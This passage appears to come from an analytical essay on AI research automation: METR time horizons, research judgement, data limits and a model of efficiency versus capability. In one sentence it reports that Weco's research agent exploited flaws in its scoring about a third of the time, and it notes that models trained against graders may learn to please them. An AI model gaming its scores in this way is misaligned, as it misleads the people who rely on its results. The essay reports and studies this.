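| METR's type of curve, with the 80% horizon set at a fifth of the 50% horizon | 5.4 hours | 8 minutes | 17% |

Nobody can say whether today's models can complete 20-minute tasks with 99% reliability, or only tasks of little more than a minute. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating it would take many more very short tasks, and the result would depend heavily on the choice of method. For month-long tasks, the newer curves give much higher success rates than a constant risk of failure would. If a failed attempt is cheap and easy to recognise, a one-in-six chance of finishing a month's work may be well worth taking.

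Ord concludes that an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail later. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data cannot establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10 per cent risk of failure in every hour and the other half carry 1 per cent. Among 30-hour tasks, about 95 per cent of those a model completes come from the easier half. The success rate therefore falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, even though the hourly risk within each task stays constant.

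Repeated runs suggest that a model's success depends heavily on the task. Zhao cites a finding by Nguyen and Fithian that in 83 per cent of METR's sets of repeated runs, every run had the same outcome, compared with about 60 per cent expected if outcomes were independent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than average success rates imply, but a researcher who learns which projects suit a model can delegate those with more confidence.

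Zhao also tested directly whether length makes the same work harder. In four experiments on an artificial task, two open models did worse on the opening steps when those steps were part of a task twice as long. Much of the drop came from the longer lists the models had to read at the start. A model that can do every step in isolation may therefore fail at some of them within a larger project, much as the long-projects view holds.

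Other work from 2026 suggests that errors build on one another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) tested ten models on tasks of increasing length and found that average success fell from 76 per cent on short tasks to 52 per cent on very long ones. Qwen3 30B, a smaller model, completed 22 per cent of long tasks, although its results on short ones implied 33 per cent. One likely reason is that agents tend to stick with a wrong guess. The three strongest models still completed at least 79 per cent of the very long tasks, so the problem was much less severe for them.

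Agents on long projects also depend on their own notes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a small mistake in those notes can change everything an agent does afterwards. The paper lists how such errors grow over hours and days as an open question, because existing reliability benchmarks cover episodes lasting minutes.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

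METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Much real work depends on earlier conversations and knowing the code. When METR paid outside contractors to fix issues in its own software, they took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. If the same ratio applied to the new tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to about 1.5 to 5.5 hours of work by someone who knows the project.

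The gap looks larger still in data from inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results with horizons measured on employees' real work. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the measured ones at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam's comparison with the best models of September 2026 implies that the measured horizons were about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

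OpenAI's agents do better on long tasks than those 12 minutes would suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If both figures describe similar work, the 50% horizon there is more than ten times as long as the 80% horizon, compared with about five times on METR's tasks. The agents would then be failing many 15-minute tasks while completing almost half of those that take two to four hours. This is a problem for the long-projects view, because length cannot be the main reason for failing a 15-minute task. Missing context or unclear instructions would explain the failures better. So would impossible tasks, an objection that Naam considers, because if a fifth of the tasks cannot be done, no model can reach 80 per cent.

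Defenders of the time horizon reply that the trend matters more than the level. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy ones. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning but were growing about as fast. If the gap between horizons on METR's tasks and on real work stays at a factor of 33, real work lags by five doublings, or 18 months.

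Naam disputes this too, because OpenAI's measured horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months is a short period, and Redwood Research estimated only a two- to threefold gap on AI companies' own tasks. But if the slower growth continues, dates taken from METR's trend will become less accurate each year. Epoch AI's results also suggest that high scores do not guarantee useful work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own staff, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. METR's new tests of judgement, covered under the case for research judgement, show a similar weakness.

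### Few long tasks, and a high price for more

A horizon estimate depends most on tasks near the length at which a model starts to fail, and METR has had few of those. *How to game the METR plot* counts 14 in the range that mattered for models at the time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's estimated horizon considerably. Many of the 14 tasks were cybersecurity contests or machine-learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do. A company could therefore raise a model's score without making the model better at long projects in general.

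Adding longer tasks to benchmarks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars. With month-long tasks, it would take 16,700 hours and, at the same hourly rate, cost over five million dollars. Each attempt would occupy a specialist for a month, during which the best models' time horizons would grow by about a fifth.

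METR's trend is more reliable than its individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results while allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that would shift the date of a month-long horizon by only a little over four months. One untested possibility is that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. Their times would then understate how fast task difficulty had risen, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

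### Better models or bigger bills

A model can also complete longer tasks because its developer spends more on running it, for instance by letting it think for longer or try several approaches. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend $23,000 a day on coding agents. If task horizons grew only because spending per task did, models might be able to complete a month-long project long before developers could afford to run hundreds of such projects.

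Anders Cairns Woodruff, a listed source for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, argues that AI's gains in capability have not come from it becoming less affordable. The right comparison for an agent's cost is the cost of a person doing the same work. At $100 an hour, a person would cost $2,700 for a 27-hour task, so an agent could use far more computing power than it would on a one-hour task and still be cheaper. Publishing time horizons at a fixed fraction of the human cost would show how much of the trend remains when spending is limited.

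### What a longer horizon returns

Suppose a project would take a person 160 hours, and a model can reliably do pieces that would take a person five hours. The researcher must split the project into 32 pieces. If explaining each piece and checking the result takes half an hour, the project takes 16 hours of the researcher's time, and one person can direct ten such projects a month.

If the model can do 40-hour pieces instead, the researcher hands over only four per project. If explaining and checking each piece still takes half an hour, one person can direct 80 projects. But if a piece eight times as long takes eight times as long to explain and check, each project still takes 16 hours of the researcher's time, and the researcher can still direct only ten. A longer horizon therefore lets a researcher direct more projects only if the time spent explaining and checking each piece grows more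 slowly than the length of the piece. Even then, running 80 projects requires enough chips for 80 sets of experiments.

People at AI companies are already delegating larger pieces of work to AI. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic figures in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The long-projects view predicts this change, but the figures measure how people work, not how much sooner the next model arrives. OpenAI says its overall progress will probably not keep pace with such measures, because research has many other possible bottlenecks.

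A small trial comes closer to measuring the return. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The two models came out about four months apart, which is roughly how long horizons take to double. But the speed-up doesn't isolate the value of one doubling, because Fable 5 is better in many ways besides its horizon and the trial used only one task, which had a clear score.

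Better evidence exists, but most of it is secret. METR's staff saw internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check how much of the acceleration came from models working alone for longer. A company could test this without revealing any methods by giving similar projects to teams whose models have different time horizons and publishing how many human hours each finished project took.

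## The case for research judgement and learning from little feedback

A laboratory could halve the human hours spent on each finished project and still learn little if most of those projects were not worth doing. As code becomes easier to produce, a team can devise and set up far more experiments than its chips can run, so it has to choose among them. On one view, this choice now limits AI research more than the work that follows it. The missing ability is research judgement, meaning skill at choosing questions and experiments, and at telling good work from bad when there is no quick way to score it.

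A second, closely related candidate is the ability to learn from little feedback. Models improve fastest where a program can check their answers, and they need far more examples than people do. An AI that could learn from a few examples, or from its own experience on the job, might acquire judgement much as junior researchers do.

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe judgement as the part of research that people still do. OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that its staff set research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic compares the stages of automation to a career in which new employees fix a fault that someone else has described, experienced ones design their own approach to a given goal, and the most senior decide what the team should build next quarter. By mid-2026 Claude could often work out how to reach a goal, but it was still much weaker than people at choosing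 one.

### Why better choices work like more chips

Suppose a team runs a thousand experiments that each use the same amount of computing power, and one in ten produces a useful finding. If the team chose better experiments and two in ten succeeded, it would get 200 findings instead of 100, the same gain as doubling its chips at the original success rate. The world's stock of AI chips has recently been doubling about every seven months.

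Judgement does not have to be very good to have this effect. Suppose a filter sorts ideas before anyone tests them and is right equally often about good and bad ideas. If one idea in ten is good, the results are as follows.

| How often the filter is right | Chosen experiments that succeed | Findings per unit of compute, relative to no filter | Ideas needed per experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
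| 60% | 14% | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 21% | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 31% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| 90% | 50% | 5.0 | 5.6 |

A filter that judges ideas correctly 70 per cent of the time doubles the useful results a team gets from the same chips, but the team needs almost three ideas for every experiment it runs. Better judgement therefore helps most when a company has more ideas than it can test, as Anthropic's staff already do.

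The current success rate of experiments limits how much better judgement can help. If one experiment in ten succeeds today, perfect judgement could raise the yield tenfold, but if half succeed, it could only double it. Counting successes is also a crude measure, because an experiment teaches very little if everyone can predict its result. Favouring safe ideas would raise the success rate but lower the value of each success.

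Research judgement matters more than the time spent on it suggests. Anthropic says that setting direction is only a single-digit percentage of the work, so by Amdahl's law, automating it would save little time until AI had made nearly everything else instantaneous. But a decision that takes an afternoon can commit thousands of chips for a month, so these decisions determine how much the company gets from its most expensive input. In the AI 2027 forecast, software progress speeds up by a further factor of five once AI can do the researcher's whole job, including judgement, rather than only the coding.

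### Why checkable skills improve first

Much of the recent gain in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, which repeats a cycle. The model attempts a problem many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to do what it did in the attempts that scored well. If a model writes a piece of code eight times and three versions pass the tests, training can use that information within seconds.

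The method is hard to apply to choosing a research direction because success there is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains in a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. A one-second check can score 86,400 attempts a day, while a three-month training run gives four scores a year. The slow score is also less informative, because a failed project involves hundreds of decisions, the result does not show which was wrong, and some good decisions fail through bad luck.

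Without a quick score, developers need a substitute. People can grade the work, but this is slow. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff manually checked whether AI-written code was ready for a project to adopt, looking for faults such as missing functions and inadequate tests. They graded one randomly chosen run per task, whereas reinforcement learning may need thousands of grades.

Developers can also use another model as the grader, but the model in training may then learn to produce work that the grader scores highly instead of good work. Or they can reward something measurable that usually accompanies good research, such as a higher benchmark score. Weco's research agent shows the danger of this, since even the improved version exploited flaws in its scoring about a third of the time. The most promising substitute may be the record of past research, because developers can ask a model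 to predict the result of an experiment that someone has already run and check its prediction against the actual result.

### METR's tests of judgement

METR added tests of this kind to its November 2026 update on model capabilities, by Kinniment and colleagues. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the designs and, according to Newsroom America, considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

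Designing an evaluation is a reasonable test of research judgement. A good evaluation measures something that matters and is hard to cheat, and nobody can confirm either quality until several models have attempted it. A human comparison would make the result easier to interpret, because METR's staff might also reject most proposals from experienced researchers at other organisations.

Models have still improved at this task. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that every model's work on it was "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Presumably a design can pass the bar without being good enough for METR to use, which would reconcile this rating with the finding that no design was useful. The improvement is fast for one year, but METR has too few such tasks to establish a trend. Matt Putz of METR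 told MIT Technology Review that judgement-heavy tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

The philosophy task tests a narrower part of judgement. No experiment can settle whether a philosophical argument is sound, so the model has to assess the reasoning itself. METR (2026) had already used a dataset of rated arguments, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it examined how much Claude Opus 5.5 might speed up AI research. But the task is only loosely connected to AI research. People also disagree about philosophy, so a model can lose marks for differing from the raters as well as for reasoning badly.

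OpenAI's debugging problems are closer to daily research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. Debugging problems usually have a definite answer, so the lack of one probably doesn't explain these failures. The hard part may be choosing what to suspect when every check is slow and a wrong guess wastes a day.

Claude does well at debugging when checks are quick and easy. A routine upgrade at Anthropic once began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and an engineer gave Claude access to the machines with little explanation. Claude changed one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the usual two or three days. Claude could guess wrong many times because it had so many running jobs to examine,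 but a researcher who can run only three large experiments can't work that way.

### Predicting which ideas will work

Several groups have tested part of research judgement using questions with checkable answers. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen and colleagues (2025) give a model a research goal, defined by a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two competing ideas, then ask it to predict which idea did better. A model that could do this reliably would let a laboratory test the stronger ideas first.

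The leading general models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even with a tool that found relevant papers. They were already good at coding and mathematics, so skill in those areas had not given them this ability. Wen and colleagues had more success with a system built for the purpose, which they also tried on unpublished projects whose results no model could have seen in training. Chan and colleagues conclude from research in this area that AI can sometimes outperform human experts at predicting which ideas will succeed.

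Small models can learn the skill too. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) built a large set of comparisons between ideas from the records of Papers with Code, a website that tracked the best results on machine-learning benchmarks. Small, cheap models trained on these comparisons predicted results at least as well as the leading general models. The paper suggests using these predictors to score the ideas of AI research agents. That would give the agents the quick feedback on judgement that reinforcement learning requires.

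These results are limited because the paper covers only language tasks and does not measure how much a predictor helps someone choose experiments. Also, a public leaderboard consists mostly of ideas that worked well enough to publish, whereas a laboratory has to choose among ideas that mostly fail, many for reasons that nobody writes up.

*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (October 2026), by researchers at Amazon and four American universities, studied a problem closer to a laboratory's. It collected more than 2,600 records of experiments on training and running language models. The experiments had used over 171,000 hours on high-end chips, or about 65 hours each. Language models predicted the outcomes of possible changes, and an automated research system used the predictions to choose which to try over several rounds, with a fixed limit on how many it could select. When the predictors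 had knowledge from earlier experiments of the same kind, the best improvement the system found was 15.8 per cent larger.

This gain is larger than it sounds, because the best result in a batch rises slowly as the batch grows. If the gains from random experiments followed a bell curve centred on zero, a team that takes the best of ten experiments would have to run about 17 to raise its expected best result by 15.8 per cent. On that assumption, the predictions helped about as much as 70 per cent more experiment compute would have. The true figure depends on how gains are distributed in each kind of research, and rare, very large successes would change it considerably.

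### Choosing the next step

Day-to-day research depends on many smaller decisions. Anthropic tested how well Claude models make them, using real sessions from early 2026 in which researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a model had scored poorly on a benchmark. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour that set the work back. For each one, Anthropic gave various Claude models the session up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

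Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons. Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. With 129 cases, each figure has a margin of error of eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

The test favours the models, because Anthropic chose moments at which the researcher had gone wrong. It therefore repeated the comparison on 127 moments at which the researcher's next step was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. Assuming success rates of 64 and 20 per cent in the two situations, Mythos Preview would make the better choice more often than the researcher only if researchers went wrong at more than two-thirds of such moments, which they surely do not. A laboratory that handed these decisions over completely in April 2026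 would therefore still have made worse ones overall.

It could have gained by using the model as an adviser. If a researcher heard both suggestions and always recognised the better one, the model's good ideas would help and its bad ones would do almost no harm. But recognising good advice takes much of the same judgement as coming up with it. The Claude that judged the test knew how each session had turned out, while a researcher in the middle of a session would have to choose without knowing that.

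### An automated researcher with a score to aim at

Also in April 2026, Anthropic published a test of a group of Claude agents on a whole research project. It gave them an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, and shared findings with one another.

A method of supervision can be judged by how much it closes the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. If each researcher worked a 40-hour week, the agents used about ten times as many hours.

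The agents designed all of these experiments, so the result is evidence against the idea that AI can only carry out other people's experiments. It is weaker evidence about judgement where no score exists, because people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents could see after each trial whether they had come closer. Their method also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A researcher with good judgement would want to know early on whether a trick was likely to work only at small scale, but the agents' score did not reward checking this.

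Peer review is a less precise test, but it has no fixed formula to exploit. Chan and colleagues describe an early AI system that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops accept much weaker papers than the main conferences, so this showed that an AI could produce a respectable small study, but not that the study was worth a laboratory's computing power.

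### Will the data run out?

If judgement comes from experience, an AI needs a great deal of recorded experience to improve itself. Some people argue that this will slow self-improvement even after AI can write all the code. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI publication Transformer, makes this case at length.

Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that AI research involves many skills that people learn only through practice, including designing experiments, running huge computing clusters and coordinating dozens of projects. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, and some of it depends on studies that nobody has run, so better learning methods would have no data to learn it from.

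Collecting the data would take time. Reed imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera, describing their work aloud and helping the AI when it got stuck. Reed thinks that developers would need months of such recordings to begin, that the first attempt would fail, and that they would then have to learn how to use this new kind of data. These delays could add several years to a takeoff.

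People who sell training data see a similar limit today. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds practice environments for several leading AI companies. To train a model to resist attacks that hide instructions in its input, the company needs experts in such attacks, and few are available to hire. McIntyre warns that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop".

AI companies have strong reasons to overcome the problem. They already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and, by some guesses, use about 20 per cent of their computing power to generate more. Still, according to Chan and colleagues, internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks for systems that are better at them than any person.

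Chan and colleagues reply that AI research can generate much of its own data. An agent changes a training program, runs it, and soon finds out whether the change helped. Each result can guide the next experiment and also serve as a training example. Progress in biology might depend on slower and more expensive physical tests, but a model doing AI research can run its tests on the same chips it runs on.

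Transformer gives two examples at opposite extremes. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, because it could play enormous numbers of games, each with a clear result. Self-driving cars have taken decades, because each trial on the road is slow and mistakes are dangerous. AI research includes both kinds of work. Making training code run faster is like chess, while deciding what should go into a three-month training run is more like driving, since a company gets few attempts and each is expensive. The reply is therefore strong for the engineering side of research but much weaker for the largest decisions.

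### Learning from less, and learning on the job

If AI could learn from far fewer examples, the shortage of data would matter much less. Tom Davidson, now at Forethought, expects AI researchers to achieve this quickly, because people show that it is possible. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, orders of magnitude less practice than Waymo needed to train its self-driving cars. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because a new driver has already spent more than 15 years seeing and moving. But even a childhood contains far less language than a language model's training data.

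Davidson extends the argument beyond AI research. An AI that could quickly learn to practise law, play Pokémon and predict which drugs will work would probably have found a general method of learning. It might then need only a little human data to confirm that the method also worked in other fields. If more data were needed, Davidson told Transformer, "The market economy will find a way." The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, and thinks companies will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recordings of experts at work in every field where they want a model to be competent.

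The two sides disagree partly about research judgement. Davidson's argument requires AI researchers to discover a new way of learning, while Reed suspects that even a very good automated researcher will be bad at finding fundamentally new approaches. In Davidson's favour, researchers can quickly measure learning from little data by training two small models on the same limited data with different methods and comparing the results. An automated researcher could therefore get frequent feedback while searching for better methods. But a method that works better at small scale might not work better at full scale, an uncertainty that also remained for Anthropic's safety agents.

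Continual learning is the ability to keep improving from one's own work after training. Today's language models mostly lack it because their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed after release. A model retains what it discovers during a project only through the text it can still read and any notes it saves, whereas a person doing the same project also develops better instincts.

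Experience of this kind can make a large difference. The contractors who worked much more slowly than the maintainers of METR's software were capable programmers, but they did not know the project. A model that sees a codebase for the first time on every task is in much the same position. A model that kept what it learned would also have an advantage no employee has, because every copy could share the lessons. A thousand copies working for eight hours each would gain 8,000 hours of experience, about four working years. How much of that experience would be useful depends on whether the copies learn different things and whether a company can combine the lessons without damaging the model's older skills.

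*Language Models as AI Research World Models*, the October 2026 study of experiment records, offers some evidence for the value of such experience. Giving models knowledge from real experiments helped them rank untested changes of the same kind much more accurately. On a scale where 1 means that the predicted order matches the true one and 0 means that the two are unrelated, their average score rose by 0.27. Across 13 language models, adding this knowledge could help more than switching to a different model or letting the model think for longer. This supports the claim that the models lacked experience more than intelligence. However, it was not full continual learning, because the researchers had collected and organised the experience for the models.

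### Does skill at checkable tasks carry over?

Companies can train directly on code and mathematics for as long as they have chips. If that training also improves research judgement, even slowly, judgement will not hold back AI research for long. Otherwise, models could become superhuman programmers that still need people to decide what they should work on.

Anthropic thinks judgement may develop in the same way as other skills that once seemed out of reach. Language models failed for years at explaining jokes, solving linguistic riddles and working out what another person believes, and then became good at them. Scores on the company's own test of next steps rose by 13 points in five months, and METR's ratings for evaluation design improved within a year. Models also improved about as fast on METR's messier tasks as on its tidier ones. The company acknowledges that the judgement separating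 a great researcher from a competent one might not come from more computing power and data, in which case progress would depend on a new idea.

Other evidence points to a weaker connection. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may have sped up less on tasks whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. Epoch suggests this may be because companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on problems in that form, but it had too little early data to be confident that the trend on WeirdML differs from the others.

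METR (2026) similarly distinguished checkable work from research as a whole when it tested Claude Mythos 5.2. In conclusions dated September, it called the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, mainly because the model did so well in a contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. The gap between performance on METR's tasks and on real work inside AI companies also suggests that success on checkable tasks isn't enough to automate research, though missing context or impossible requests may explain part of the gap.

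The studies of prediction suggest why gains in coding might carry over only partly to research judgement. Models that are strong at coding, such as o3, could only guess which research ideas would work, and small models with the right training matched much larger ones. In each case, information about past experiments improved the predictions. Judgement inside AI companies may therefore improve through training on the companies' own research, and outsiders cannot tell this apart from a side effect of better coding. The cause may not matter much for the speed of AI progress. As Chan and colleagues note, no one has better data on AI research than the companies doing it, and every automated experiment adds to that data.

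It is still unclear how well such experience carries over to different kinds of research. In the October study, knowledge from other kinds of experiment still raised the best improvement by 11.6 per cent, nearly three-quarters as much as knowledge from the same kind did. But all nine research settings involved adjusting language models of a familiar type and measuring the result. No archive of such experiments shows whether an idea would work if it were as different from today's models as the Transformer was from its predecessors. If progress depends on ideas like that, judgement could remain the bottleneck long after AI has learned to choose well among ordinary experiments.

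## The case for making AI cheaper to run

Suppose an AI learned to judge ideas as new as the Transformer once was. If its developer could afford to run only ten copies, that would add only ten good researchers, and the leading companies already employ thousands. On this view, the bottleneck is the computing power needed for inference, because it determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. A company might have a model able to do the work and still see no acceleration until each copy needed far less computing power.

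### Counting AI workers

Language models read and write text in tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word. To estimate the size of an AI workforce, forecasters divide the number of tokens a company's chips can produce in a day by the number an AI uses to do one person's daily work.

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated how many AI workers OpenAI could run by dividing the tokens it could generate in a day by the tokens needed for a person's daily work. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for running models, and GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion arithmetic operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. An estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages came to about 20 trillion. Epoch AI noted that people think at about 380 words a minute, or some 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate OpenAI could run 80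 million workers. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Based on the same figures, an expert-hour of AI work would cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour.

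The supplement to the September 2026 paper by Chan and colleagues uses this method. It puts OpenAI's capacity at 10 trillion tokens a day and one researcher-day at 500,000 tokens, the average that models produced in runs of up to eight hours on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning problems. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers. With an error of about ten times in either direction, the range is 2 million to 200 million, which is the basis for the paper's claim that one developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

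The estimate of 20 million depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that an AI as good as an expert would cost about as much to run as today's systems do. If it had to think 100 times as long, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000. The second is that all of OpenAI's inference compute goes to research rather than to serving customers. If research got 5 per cent, the 200,000 would shrink to 10,000, roughly the number of people Epoch AI thought the leading laboratories employed in total.

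Actual bills also suggest a smaller workforce. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a programmer whose 100 coding agents cost about $13,000 each per month, or $3,000 after optimisation. Even at the lower price, a million agents would cost $36 billion a year. Anthropic was spending close to $40 billion a year on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026). The comparison is too pessimistic, because an AI developer pays less to run agents than its customers do and agents can work through the night, but it still makes a workforce in the tens of millions look unlikely at today's costs.

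AI companies currently use far fewer than a million AI researchers. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Cheaper copies would help less while each needs this much supervision, so anyone arguing for cheap inference has to explain how it combines with better abilities.

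### Why neither more copies nor more skills is enough

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the most careful version of the argument. It models AI research as a large collection of tasks, all of them necessary. People can do every task, and AI can do a share α of them, which Tadepalli calls capability. Efficiency, ν, is how much AI gets done per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do.

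Tadepalli's split between efficiency and capability is unusual. Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it more cheaply as interchangeable, so if a model starts writing better code for the same cost, that counts as a gain in efficiency. Capability increases only when AI can do a task it could not do before.

The company has L human researchers and a stock Z of chips for inference, and neither grows. Its AI workforce, measured in researcher-equivalents, is X = νZ. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ between zero and one. If the company assigns people and AI as well as it can, its research capacity is

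R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

This holds as long as people have enough work on the tasks that AI can't do. Once α exceeds X/(L + X), some people also work on the tasks that AI can do, and capacity is L + X. The table uses these formulas with Tadepalli's central value, σ = 0.61, and shows capacity as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

| AI workforce relative to human staff | AI can do 50% of tasks | AI can do 90% | AI can do 99% |
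|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10 times | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 times | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 times | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |

When AI can do half of the tasks, going from 100 to 1,000 AI workers per person adds almost nothing to capacity, because the half that people must do limits the whole. Even an unlimited AI workforce could not raise capacity above L/(1−α)^(1/(1−σ)), which is 5.9 times the human level in this case. Economists call this a Baumol effect, in which the tasks that don't improve come to dominate the total cost.

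Progress also stalls, for a different reason, if AI gains capability but not efficiency. If there are only as many AI workers as human staff, learning more tasks cannot take capacity above twice the human level, because the same AI workers have to cover more kinds of work. Efficiency gains play the same role as population growth in models of the wider economy. In those models, a fixed number of researchers can't sustain steady growth because ideas keep getting harder to find.

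### The two conditions

Tadepalli turns this into a condition for an explosion by assuming that research capacity, R, raises the level of AI technology, A, which in turn raises both efficiency and capability. The growth rate of A is proportional to R^λ/A^β. Efficiency is proportional to A^η, and the share of tasks that only people can do is A^(−μ).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| λ | How much progress speeds up with more research; below one if researchers duplicate work |
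| β | How quickly ideas get harder to find |
| η | Percentage rise in efficiency when A rises by 1 per cent |
| μ | Percentage fall in the human-only share of tasks when A rises by 1 per cent |
| σ | How easily one research task substitutes for another |

Progress keeps accelerating with fixed chips and staff only if both of these hold:

efficiency returns: r_E = λη/β > 1

capability returns: r_C = λμ/((1−σ)β) > 1.

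Efficiency returns, r_E, are the returns to research effort, r, for inference, meaning the number of times inference efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Capability returns measure the same thing for the ceiling placed on research by tasks that only humans can do. The lower of the two eventually determines the pace of progress. If r_E is 0.8, progress cannot keep accelerating, however fast capability improves.

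In this model, an explosion can happen without full automation if the human-only share shrinks fast enough, even though it never reaches zero. The conditions for an explosion therefore depend on rates of change that someone could measure today.

### A coin toss, with efficiency the likely limit

If research and technology both grew steadily in the past, each return equals a ratio of observed growth rates. For efficiency, r_E = g_ν/g_R, where g_ν is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research staff. Tadepalli estimates that research staff multiplied by about 2.4 each year (a logarithmic growth rate of 0.86) and efficiency by about 2.5 (0.92), so r_E = 0.92/0.86 ≈ 1.07.

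No data show directly what share of research tasks AI can do, so Tadepalli infers its growth from METR's time horizons. The reasoning is that a model can do the tasks shorter than its horizon, so if one knows how working hours divide between short and long tasks, a longer horizon translates into a larger share. In METR's data, each doubling of the horizon would take over about 60 per cent of the hours that remain. The formula is

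r_C = k × s × g_h / ((1−σ) × g_R),

where g_h = 1.93 is the yearly growth of the horizon in logarithms, s = 0.46 is the part of that growth due to software and not to more training compute, and k = 1.31 describes how quickly long tasks thin out. With unrounded inputs, r_C comes to 3.45.

Because every input is uncertain, Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations from the plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
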